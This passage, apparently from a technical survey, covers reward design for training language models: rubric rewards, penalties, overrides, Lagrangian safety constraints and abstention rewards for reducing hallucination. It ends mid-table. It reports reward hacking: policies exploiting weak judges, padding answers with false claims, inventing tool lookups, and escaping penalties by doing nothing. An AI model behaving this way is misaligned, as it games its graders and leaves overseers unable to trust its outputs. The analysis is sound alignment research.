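The studies in this part use no learned reward, yet they find much the same exploitation as studies that do. A developer concerned that learned rewards are too easy to exploit might replace them with written criteria covering everything that matters. Rubric-based training does this by making the weighted share of criteria met the entire reward, as in the medical consultation case described earlier.

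Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on medical and scientific rubrics with a cheap judge and regularly regraded the output with a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much. On the medical benchmark, both scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheap judge's kept rising to 72%. On the scientific benchmark, the stronger judge's score dropped by about 22 points. The divergence suggests that the policy was learning to exploit the cheap judge, since a judge that was only too generous would produce a constant gap. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced the same effect by planting known biases in a judge, which lets researchers identify when the exploitation begins.

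Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a better judge helps. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit and measured the share of those credits that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. The two judges failed in similar ways, giving credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion, merely implied the required point, or was on the right topic without making the right claim.

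The rubric was still flawed even with a strong judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had frontier models compare the medical answers from before and after training. These judges chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when following the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers were longer and contained more false claims. Similar padding also occurs under factuality rewards.

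The researchers' explanation supports the use of penalties. These rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to whether a response contained something, and only 8.6% to whether it was correct or left something out. Listing the facts a good answer should include is much easier than listing every way an answer can mislead or ramble. The evidence is a correlation from one training run per setting, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave testing targeted negative criteria to future work.

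Other researchers have tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. Yang and colleagues hide a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick works every time. On the scientific task with the largest model, this reduced the drop late in training from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18. *RubricArmor* (2026) aims to repair a rubric's defects before training starts.

These studies don't show that a learned reward plus penalties beats a good rubric, because none of them compared the two directly. The closest comparison is an OpenAI ablation in which Mu and colleagues removed the learned reward on safety prompts and trained on the fitted rules alone. The medium model avoided disallowed content 94.1% of the time and met 91.3% of safe requests, compared with 94.5% and 93.7% with the learned reward included. The standard errors exceed one percentage point, so the differences are small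 at most. The learned reward may therefore add little where a content policy describes the ideal reply in detail. Counselling and fiction are different. A model trained only to avoid Dynalize's 20 counselling faults could avoid nearly all of them by writing almost nothing, much as the agents in *RLVP* escaped every penalty by leaving their tasks undone.

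## Letting a violation override or constrain the learned reward

When a penalty is subtracted from a learned reward, a response with a fault can still score well if the rest of it is good enough. The case for a stricter method is that no amount of quality should make up for some faults. Good writing doesn't compensate for a racist insult, because the person insulted is often not the person who gets the help. An invented drug dose is more dangerous in a clear, persuasive answer, because the reader is more likely to act on it.

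A fixed deduction can also become too small to offset the reward model's scores as the policy learns to exploit that model. Fitting the weights to data, as Mu and colleagues did, sets a sensible penalty size at the start of training, but only one for each type of request. With a priority rule, the developer doesn't have to choose a penalty size, only state which responses must rank below others. Overrides apply such a rule to each response, while constraint limits apply one to the average over many responses.

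### A switch between two reward models

Meta trained its chat model Llama 2 with two reward models, one for helpfulness ($R_h$) and one for safety ($R_s$), each scoring from 0 to 1. *Llama 2* (2023) gives the rule that chose between them:

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt carries a safety tag or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Meta tagged prompts that might draw unsafe responses and used only the safety score as the reward for those prompts. For other prompts, the reward was the helpfulness score if the safety score was at least 0.15, and the safety score otherwise. An answer to an untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.9 would earn 0.9 if its safety score was 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score was 0.14.

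Because the switch substitutes a safety score rather than a constant, worse responses still receive lower rewards. Meta also converted the scores to log-odds before the update, which widens the gaps at the bottom of the scale. For example, 0.14 becomes −1.8 and 0.01 becomes −4.6. However, an unsafe response can still rank above a safe one. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 outranks a safe but useless answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

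Meta's experiments don't isolate the effect of the switch, because they varied the amount of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside about 900,000 helpfulness examples. More safety data raised the average safety score and left the average helpfulness score unchanged, both measured with Meta's own reward models. Needless refusals also rose, though they stayed near 0.05% on ordinary prompts. They were much more common on 210 borderline prompts, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

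### A penalty sized to each group

In creative writing, a client may want a slogan of at most 15 words. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, AAAI 2026) gives an example in which the reward model scores a 16-word slogan at 9.0 and a 13-word one at 8.9, even though the client can't use the longer one. The researchers therefore use a judge that checks every constraint in the prompt and returns a single yes or no, so partial compliance counts as failure.

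RLMR subtracts a penalty $\delta$ from each violating response, but recalculates it for every group so that no violator can end up above average. Take $n$ responses with learned rewards $r_i$, of which $k$ break a constraint, and let $r_{\max}$ be the highest reward among the violators. The deductions lower the group's average by $k\delta/n$. For the best violator to land at least $\gamma$ below the new average,

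$$r_{\max} - \delta \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i r_i - k\delta\Big) - \gamma \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \delta \;\ge\; \frac{n\,r_{\max} + n\gamma - \sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

Liao and colleagues generally set $\gamma$ to 0.5. In the four-response illustration, with the toxic answer at 3.0 and the others at 2.4, 1.0 and 0.2, this gives a penalty of $\delta = (12 + 2 - 6.6)/3 = 2.47$. The toxic answer's reward drops to 0.53, and the group average becomes 1.03. As shown earlier, the useful range of penalties for this group runs from 1.8 to 5.8. RLMR sets each group's penalty slightly above the lower end of that group's range.

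The formula does not keep $\delta$ below the upper end. If the helpful and bland answers were toxic as well, $\delta$ would rise to 7.4 and the refusal would be the only response with a positive advantage. This is unavoidable because advantages within a group sum to zero. If every violating response gets a negative advantage, some compliant response must get a positive one, however poor it is.

When every response breaks a constraint, $n-k$ is zero and no penalty works. The researchers discard those groups, along with groups whose rewards are all very high or all very low, and draw new prompts. They tested this resampling on the model Qwen2.5-32B, separately from the penalty. In the table below, WritingBench and WriteEval measure writing quality, and ComplexBench and IFEval measure instruction following.

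| Training signal | WritingBench | WriteEval | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 6.14 | 3.93% | 74.78% | 83.36% |
| Learned reward only | 7.05 | 7.95% | 68.42% | 80.41% |
| Judge's verdict only | 5.73 | 1.24% | 83.94% | 82.77% |
| Equal-weight average of the two | 7.13 | 6.40% | 73.91% | 84.04% |
| Group-sized penalty | 7.34 | 9.31% | 77.83% | 87.14% |
| Group-sized penalty with resampling | 7.93 | 11.56% | 79.04% | 86.65% |

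The penalty alone accounts for 3.9 of the 5.1 points gained over the equal-weight average on ComplexBench, and for the whole gain on IFEval. On WritingBench it accounts for only 0.21 of the 0.80 points gained, and resampling accounts for the rest. The penalty thus mainly improved compliance, as intended, without making the writing worse.

The baseline was weak, since Liao and colleagues tried only one fixed weighting. RLMR also scored lower than the average on ComplexBench (52.4% against 53.9%) when used with a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rules covered length, format and content restrictions, so the results are only indirect evidence about toxic or false text.

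### Zeroing and scaling the reward

An invented tool result is a natural candidate for an absolute rule, because everything the model builds on it is unsupported. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, gave models a tool for looking up written safety rules. Before training, the models sometimes made up the rules and pretended to have retrieved them. The reward therefore includes a factor $P_h$ that is 0 when a judge finds an invented lookup:

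$$R = P_h\,P_f\,(R_s + R_c - P_r)$$

A safe answer to a harmful request receives a reward of 1.5. On sensitive but harmless requests, a safe answer receives 0.5, and complying adds another 1.0. $P_r$ subtracts 0.4 for each faulty tool call, and $P_f$ penalises broken formatting. A safety classifier supplies $R_s$ and $R_c$, so the design has no learned reward.

As in *RUBAS*, a response can score lower than the override's constant. An unsafe answer to a harmful request after one faulty call gets −0.4, so a policy that can't use the tool properly would score higher by inventing the result.

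The study's ablations don't isolate the effect of zeroing. The researchers trained a version without the tool, but this necessarily removed the penalties for invented and faulty lookups too. Reinforcement learning as a whole cut over-refusal in their 4-billion-parameter model from 16.3% to 6.0% and raised its safety score from 96.0% to 98.9%. These results may look better than they should because a classifier from the same Qwen3-Guard family supplied the training reward and graded the benchmarks.

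Wang and colleagues did isolate a different penalty, a deduction of 0.1 for consulting the rules on sensitive prompts. They wanted the model to consult the rules only when necessary, but within 50 training steps it had stopped consulting them on those prompts altogether. The likely cause is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, which turns the 0.1 into a full-sized advantage when the responses are otherwise equally good. Subtracting a small penalty is therefore not always milder than overriding the reward.

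OpenAI used a graded form of zeroing for GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, multiply a helpfulness score $h$ by a safety score $s$, both between 0 and 1:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A response with a severe violation has $s = 0$ and gets no reward, while one with a borderline violation keeps part of its reward. Helpfulness includes offering safe alternatives when the model can't do what the user asked. If a user asks for exact electrical settings for igniting fireworks at a distance, then with invented helpfulness and safety scores, a full technical answer might get $1.0 \times 0.2 = 0.2$, a bare refusal $0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.2$, and a refusal that points to safety standards and licensed professionals $0.6 \times 1.0 = 0.6$. Multiplication penalises both the unsafe answer and the unhelpful refusal.

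In a controlled comparison with refusal training, the new method made responses to ambiguous requests safer and responses to plainly harmful ones about as safe. The remaining failures were less severe, and helpfulness rose. The test used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses to each. Yuan and colleagues changed the demonstrations as well as the reward, so the gains can't be attributed to the reward alone.

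The financial technology group T-Tech applied a softer factor to a customer-support agent. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, again use no learned reward. Judges score how well the retrieved evidence supports the answer and how much of the verified information in a human operator's reply it covers. The total is then multiplied by

$$0.4 + 0.6\,(1 - v)$$

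where $v$ is the severity of rule violations, from 0 to 1. The severity adds up the weights of ten yes-or-no checks, from 0.1 for minor faults to 0.5 for breaches such as disclosing restricted information, plus a smaller term for missing what the customer wanted. One breach with a weight of 0.5 reduces the factor to 0.7. Two reduce it to 0.4, and further violations cost nothing.

Under this design, a high learned reward can outweigh a violation. An answer that would have earned 0.9 still gets 0.63 after one serious breach, more than a compliant answer worth 0.6. However, the ablations isolate the rule's effect better than those for zeroing do. An earlier version of the factor used a judge's single overall compliance score in place of $1 - v$.

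| Base reward | Rule factor | Answers flagged | Customer's need addressed | Requests answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced support and coverage | None | 26.7% | 60.2% | 70.0% |
| Balanced support and coverage | Overall compliance score | 17.2% | 59.1% | 79.8% |
| Mostly support | Overall compliance score | 12.3% | 60.5% | 78.2% |
| Mostly support | Weighted severity | 8.1% | 70.5% | 89.3% |

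Adding the first factor cut flagged answers by 9.5 points with the base reward unchanged, and the agent answered more requests. The benchmark's judge flags rule violations as well as unsupported claims, so some of that drop comes from better compliance with the rules. Replacing the overall score with weighted severity helped again, but Stoianov and colleagues introduced the ten checks and the term for the customer's need together, so the gain may not come from grading severity.

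### Setting a limit and letting the price follow

With a constraint, designers set how much violation to tolerate instead of how heavily to penalize each violation. Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University brought this approach to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They asked annotators to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harm, and to label each response as safe or unsafe. They trained a reward model $R$ on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* $C$, which is a learned score rather than a written rule, on the harm rankings and safety labels.

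The labels give the cost a zero point, which a score fitted to comparisons alone does not naturally have. The researchers assigned a cost of 0 to an imagined response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Training then pushes the costs of unsafe responses above 0 and those of safe responses below it. When they used a plain safety classifier's output as the cost instead, harmlessness improved much less.

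They first wrote the constraint as $C \le 0$ for every response to every prompt. Because training can't guarantee that, they relaxed it to an average. With $J_R$ for the expected learned reward and $J_C = \mathbb{E}[C] + d$ for the expected cost plus a safety margin $d$, the problem becomes

$$\max_\pi\ J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le 0$$

The Lagrangian method folds the limit into the objective with a weight $\lambda \ge 0$:

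$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[\,J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,J_C(\pi)\,\big]$$

If a policy exceeds the limit, $J_C$ is positive, and a large enough $\lambda$ can make the bracket arbitrarily low. If the policy is within the limit, the bracket is lowest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals $J_R$. The policy with the best worst case is therefore the most helpful one within the limit. Training approaches it by alternating between improving the policy for the current $\lambda$ and adjusting $\lambda$.

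The slope of the bracket with respect to $\lambda$ is $-J_C$, so moving downhill means adding a multiple of $J_C$ to $\lambda$. Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of $\lambda$, which keeps the weight positive, and the chain rule then adds a factor of $\lambda$:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

In their third round of training, $\lambda$ started at 1, the step size $\alpha$ was 0.04, and the average cost had to stay at or below −3, which makes $d = 3$. Suppose the average cost is first +2:

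- $J_C = 2 + 3 = 5$, so $\ln\lambda_1 = 0 + 0.04 \times 1 \times 5 = 0.20$ and $\lambda_1 = 1.22$.
- The heavier penalty makes the policy safer, and the average cost falls to −5. Now $J_C = -2$, so $\ln\lambda_2 = 0.20 - 0.04 \times 1.22 \times 2 = 0.10$ and $\lambda_2 = 1.11$.

The policy update divides the combined signal by $1+\lambda$, so raising the weight $\lambda$ changes the balance between the learned reward and the penalty without enlarging the step. In this example, the learned reward's share of the signal falls from 50% to 45%, then rises to 47%.

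Over three rounds, the share of responses to the researchers' own test prompts that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful. These gains can't be attributed entirely to the multiplier, because the second and third rounds added new attack prompts and every round used fresh annotations.

Dai and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of adapting the weight by comparing their adaptive method with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than the adaptive one, with GPT-4 as the judge. This is somewhat surprising because, in an idealised problem, using the adaptive method's final weight from the start would lead to the same best policy. The advantage may come from adapting during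 a short training run, or the researchers may have missed a better fixed weight, such as one between 2 and 5. Neither this study nor RLMR tested its method against additive weights fitted to data.

Also in 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues applied the same mathematics to reward hacking. According to Girgis and colleagues' summary, the method sets thresholds on the separate components of a combined reward and lets the weights adjust so that the policy doesn't over-optimise any of them. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplements the method with a single reward model. This version first trains policies without a KL penalty and compares their reward with a more trusted score to find the point past which more reward stops being an improvement. It then trains a policy to reach that level of reward while staying as close as possible to the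 starting model. This makes the learned reward a constraint, which also limits how much a policy can gain by breaking a rule.

### Changes since 2023

Later work has mostly changed how the weight behaves and what the limit measures. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets a fixed maximum for the weight so that it can't keep rising when the policy never gets within the limit. If the maximum is too low, the policy will stay over the limit. The language-model experiment tested whether training converges, using a model with only 70 million parameters, so it provides little evidence about full-sized assistants.

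Girgis and colleagues make the weights on the reward and the constraints add up to 1. A constraint can then dominate the update without enlarging it, but one that the policy can't satisfy will still leave little weight for the reward. In a test on a small grid, an agent had to reach a goal while spending no more than 1% of the time on lava or with a low battery. Learning was more stable when the researchers normalised each signal before combining them. Their other tests covered driving and mathematics, not toxic text.

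*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive weight with a fixed one that applies only when the batch's average cost exceeds the limit. This removes a source of instability, but a harmful response receives no penalty if its batch's average is within the limit. An adaptive weight would usually still penalize it.

Other researchers have reduced the computing Safe RLHF needs or extended the method. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) addresses Safe RLHF's need to train three models by adapting the constrained problem to direct preference optimization, which learns from comparisons without a reinforcement learning loop. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies Safe RLHF to models that take images as well as text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) makes the trade-off while the model generates text, without changing its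 weights.

That last paper also describes two replacements for the average. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets the safety condition. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs, not just their average.

### What these designs give up

Overriding the reward with a constant treats mild and severe violations alike, and it also discards the reward model's assessment of the rest of the answer. One defense is that the policy should learn quality from the compliant responses in the group. Other designs keep some of the discarded information. Llama 2's switch preserves the severity of the violation but not the quality of the answer. RLMR subtracts the same amount from every violating response, which preserves their quality ranking but ignores severity.

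A floor at zero does more damage where violations are common. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce an exact sentence, using a program to check the output and no learned reward. Under a yes-or-no reward, a model that already produced the sentence about 3.5% of the time made no progress for about 40 steps, then learned the task. A model that produced it about 0.5% of the time never learned. With eight responses per prompt, a group would contain a success about 25% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second, and a model learns nothing from a group without one. Clay and colleagues found that rewarding outputs for getting closer to the target can teach a model behaviour it almost never shows at first.

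For toxicity, few groups consist entirely of violations, because most responses from a modern assistant are already clean. An override is harder to use for hallucination in long answers. If each of 30 claims has an independent 97% chance of being right, only 40% of answers are free of errors, and at 95% the figure is 21%. An override triggered by any error would set the reward for most of these answers to zero, whether they contained one mistake or ten. Graded factors such as $s$ and $v$ are better suited to these errors.

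The harm from wrong verdicts also depends on how common the fault is. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below Llama 2's threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. If half of the test responses were unsafe, for example, the threshold would have wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe ones. If only 1% were unsafe, the same error rates would mean that about 12 of every 13 flagged responses were safe. Subtraction lowers the reward of each falsely flagged response by a fixed amount, whereas an override discards the whole reward, and RLMR penalizes a falsely flagged response more the better it is.

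Random errors largely average out over thousands of responses, and a stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms. But if the errors are systematic, such as flagging a dialect, an override would teach the policy to avoid that dialect. The share of answers flagged also depends on the judge, ranging from 1.5% to 9.5% when Stoianov and colleagues had four judges grade the same agent's answers. T-Tech's factor limits the effect of a false alarm, because even a response with the maximum severity keeps 40% of its reward.

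Limits on an average have the opposite weakness. They tolerate violations by design. Under Safe RLHF's limit of −3, nine very safe responses with a cost of −10 each would offset one extremely harmful response with a cost of +20, since the average would be −7. Counting violations instead of averaging scores, as Girgis and colleagues do, prevents this. But a 1% limit on violations would still allow a model to insult one group of users in half its answers to them, if answers to that group made up no more than 2% of the total. Separate limits for each group would help, but only for groups the developer thought to list.

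Sampling error can also make a policy appear to meet a limit that it violates. A policy that breaks the rule 2% of the time would show a rate below 1% in about 6% of batches of 512 responses. A confidence requirement like the one in HC-RLHF addresses that kind of error. Defenders of limits can also point out that no reward-based method rules out every violation, and that a limit at least makes the developer state a tolerated level and measure against it. Dai and colleagues recommend adding checks before and after the model responds.

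## Penalising wrong answers while sparing "I don't know"

An override ranks a false answer below every acceptable one, but a model asked a factual question can also decline to answer. Many hallucination researchers think the main fault in common rewards is that they score "I don't know" no higher than a mistake. In their view, models guess because training rewards guessing, and the remedy is to penalise errors more than abstentions. The experiments below all train on whether the answer is correct, sometimes with extra scores from a judge. None of them uses a learned reward.

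### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student sitting an exam. Suppose the grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including a blank. Any answer that might be right then scores more than 0 on average, so abstaining is never the best response, however unsure the model is. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday, which is right about once in 365 tries, scores better on average than abstaining.

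The first part of their argument explains where false answers come from. A model can't work out an arbitrary fact, such as a birthday, from patterns in text, so it tends to err on facts its training data rarely mention. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors.

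The other part explains why later training leaves many of these errors in place. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose data, algorithms and models partly by these scores, so models keep guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, yet its accuracy was slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

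This evidence concerns how developers test models, and how strongly those tests shape training is an inference. Training directly encourages guessing when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, as in many reinforcement learning runs. Learned rewards may also encourage guessing, because, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues, annotators often prefer confident answers to hedged ones.

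OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. How often it should abstain depends on how heavily errors are penalised.

### How sure a model should be before it answers

Give a correct answer +1, a wrong one $-\lambda$ and an abstention 0. A model whose answer has a chance $p$ of being right can expect

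$$p - \lambda(1-p)$$

from answering. This beats the 0 for abstaining only if

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$ the threshold is 50%, and with $\lambda = 4$ it is 80%. A model that is 70% likely to be right earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average under the first penalty, so it should answer. Under the second it earns 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so it should abstain. A developer who wants a threshold of $t$ can set $\lambda = t/(1-t)$, which is 9 for a threshold of 90%.

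Partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. Kalai and colleagues show in the 2026 paper that scoring correct answers 1, abstentions $t$ and wrong answers 0 produces the same threshold. GRPO gives identical advantages under either scheme because the two sets of scores differ only by a shift and a rescaling.

The threshold changes when a developer subtracts the penalty from a learned reward. Suppose the reward model cannot tell true answers from false ones and scores any confident answer $g$ points above "I don't know". With a deduction of $\lambda$ for false answers, answering pays when $g - \lambda(1-p) > 0$, or

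$$p > 1 - \frac{g}{\lambda}$$

In the four-response illustration, the helpful, clean answer scored 2.2 higher than the needless refusal. With that gap, a penalty of 3 would put the threshold at 27% and a penalty of 10 would put it at 78%. With any penalty below 2.2, guessing would earn more reward than abstaining, however unsure the model was. So a developer who adds a factuality penalty to a learned reward needs to know how much lower the reward model scores abstention than an answer, and that gap will vary from prompt to prompt.

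These formulas also depend on the model's ability to estimate its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 and stated the scoring rule in each prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for errors rose. But at penalties equivalent to 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

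### TruthRL: three rewards instead of two

Wei and colleagues tested the idea in training. Their method, TruthRL, uses GRPO, and they compared two rewards:

| Response | Binary reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1 | +1 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0 |
| Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The three-way reward is the case $\lambda = 1$, which gives a threshold of 50%. Another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, is used to check whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference answer.

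Under the binary reward, a group containing only a false answer and an abstention gives the policy no signal. If the group also contains a correct answer, the update penalises the false answer and the abstention equally. In Wei and colleagues' runs with the binary reward, abstention soon fell to almost nothing.

Under the three-way reward, when an abstention is paired with a false answer, the abstention gets an advantage of +1 and the false answer gets −1. In larger groups, the abstention's advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones, because the group's average reward is then below the abstention's reward of 0. With one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers, the abstention gets +0.30. With two right answers, one abstention and one wrong answer, it gets −0.30. Abstention is penalised only if right answers outnumber wrong ones, although Wei and colleagues describe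 it as penalised in any group that contains a correct response. The reward thus encourages abstention on questions the model usually gets wrong, and nobody has to label those questions in advance.

Wei and colleagues trained their models on CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions. In one setting the model could consult up to 50 retrieved web pages per question, and in the other it had to rely on memory. The prompt told it to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. These are the results on CRAG for Llama-3.1-8B:

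| | Correct | False | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| *With retrieval* | | | |
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| RLHF baseline | 52.7% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Binary reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-way reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| *Without retrieval* | | | |
| Before training | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% |
| RLHF baseline | 36.7% | 35.3% | 28.0% |
| Binary reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0.0% |
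| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

With retrieval, the three-way reward cut false answers by more than half while still raising accuracy by 7.8 points. The binary reward raised accuracy by 3.7 points more, so the gain comes from training on correctness in general. But the three-way reward left the rate of false answers 20.1 points lower than the binary reward did. On these figures, the three-way reward produces the better model if a false answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

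Without retrieval, accuracy fell slightly below its starting level. The loss was larger for the other main model, Qwen2.5-7B, whose correct answers on CRAG fell from 30.6% to 24.9% while its false answers fell from 48.1% to 8.7%. Under the binary reward, it answered 35.3% correctly.

The Llama model trained with the three-way reward mostly abstained when it should have. On a set of hard CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, it abstained 84.5% of the time and gave false answers to the rest, while the model trained with the binary reward gave false answers to nearly all of them. When two other judge models regraded the CRAG answers, the share of false answers stayed between 18% and 20%, so the policy had not simply learned to produce answers that the training judge scored highly.

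The RLHF baseline is the closest the study comes to a learned reward. Wei and colleagues attribute the method to Ouyang and colleagues' 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, but they don't describe the reward model or the preferences used to train it. The baseline reduced false answers on CRAG, but without retrieval it increased them on the other three benchmarks. This is weak evidence about learned rewards in general, because the result would depend on whether the annotators favoured abstention. The study also didn't test the combination directly by adding the error penalty to this baseline.

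Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining, $a$. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the confidence threshold for answering is $(1+a)/2$. At $a = -0.5$ (a 25% threshold), the model gave 57.7% correct and 26.9% false answers. At $a = 0.5$ (a 75% threshold), it gave 50.5% correct and 15.8% false. Raising $a$ from 0 to 0.5 lost six correct answers for every 3.6 false ones it removed.

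The accuracy of the verifier mattered far more. When a simple rule-based program replaced the language model as judge, the policy abstained on about 96% of questions and answered almost none correctly. This is probably because such a program rejects correct answers that are worded unexpectedly, which makes answering look riskier than it is. If a verifier accepts only 60% of correct answers, a model needs to be 83% sure before answering has a positive expected reward at $\lambda = 1$. At $\lambda = 4$, even certainty isn't enough, so a heavier error penalty needs a more accurate verifier.

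### When abstention takes over

Other researchers have found the three-way reward hard to control. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions with four options, to which they added "I don't know". A program checked the chosen letter. They kept +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and varied the reward for abstaining:

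| Abstention reward | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: correct / false / abstained | Qwen-3-4B: correct / false / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0.0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0.0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

At −0.5, a blind guess among four options does as well as abstaining, and neither model abstained. Over the rest of the range, Granite went from almost never abstaining to always abstaining, while Qwen still answered most questions. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points mean little, but sampling noise can't explain Granite's rise from 0% to 100%.

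Jha and colleagues attribute the contrast to size, with larger models tolerating abstention rewards better. Starting accuracy may be a simpler explanation. When forced to answer every question, the original Granite got 46.8% right, for an average score of −0.06. At that accuracy, a policy that cannot yet distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would score higher by abstaining on every question, whether the abstention reward is 0 or 0.3. Qwen got 67.5% right and averaged +0.35, so it would score higher by answering everything than by abstaining on everything at all four settings. If starting accuracy is the reason, the same reward could make a much larger model collapse on sufficiently hard questions.

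On open-ended mathematics questions, Granite had the opposite problem. Before training it abstained on 0.03% of them, so with eight responses per prompt, only about one group in 400 would contain an abstention for the update to reinforce. After training it never abstained. Jha and colleagues tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". Reinforcement learning on mathematics then produced 35% correct answers, 26% false ones and 39% abstentions. They present this as an improvement on the untrained model, which got about half wrong. But reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning had produced 66% correct answers and 34% false ones, so adding the fine-tuning reduced correct answers by 31 percentage points and false ones by 8.

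### Tying the reward to what the model knows

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, traced how the collapse happens. They sampled groups of eight responses to factual questions and set aside the groups that could not affect abstention. The most common type of remaining group contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Any reward that ranks abstention above an error gives abstention a positive advantage in these groups, so the policy learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. Once every response in a group is an abstention, all the advantages are zero and learning stops. Gao and colleagues call this the "abstention trap". At a batch size of 64, the three-way reward drove their model to 100% abstention. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically.

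KARL makes the reward for abstaining depend on whether the model seems to know the answer. Abstaining scores −1 if at least one of the model's eight responses to a question is correct, and +1 if none is. A correct answer always scores +1 and a wrong one −1, as judged by a language model with access to the reference answer.

This lowers the threshold as well as adapting it. Suppose each attempt at a question has a chance $p$ of being right, and the other seven responses all attempt an answer. An abstention earns +1 only if all seven are wrong, so it pays better than answering when

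$$(1-p)^7 > p$$

which is true below about 20%, compared with 50% under the three-way reward. But as more of the group abstains, fewer attempts remain that could turn up a correct answer. With only one other attempt the threshold is back at 50%, so the new reward alone does not remove the trap.

Gao and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a plain reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Under this reward, groups with only errors and abstentions produce no update, so they can't push the policy towards abstaining. The other half use the KARL reward, which preserves some abstention. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward. The table shows results without retrieval on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

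| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B: correct / false / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / false / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 / 55.3 / 6.0% | 23.0 / 44.5 / 32.5% |
| Binary | 56.3 / 43.7 / 0.0% | 37.0 / 63.0 / 0.0% |
| Three-way | 34.9 / 11.5 / 53.6% | 11.9 / 5.1 / 83.0% |
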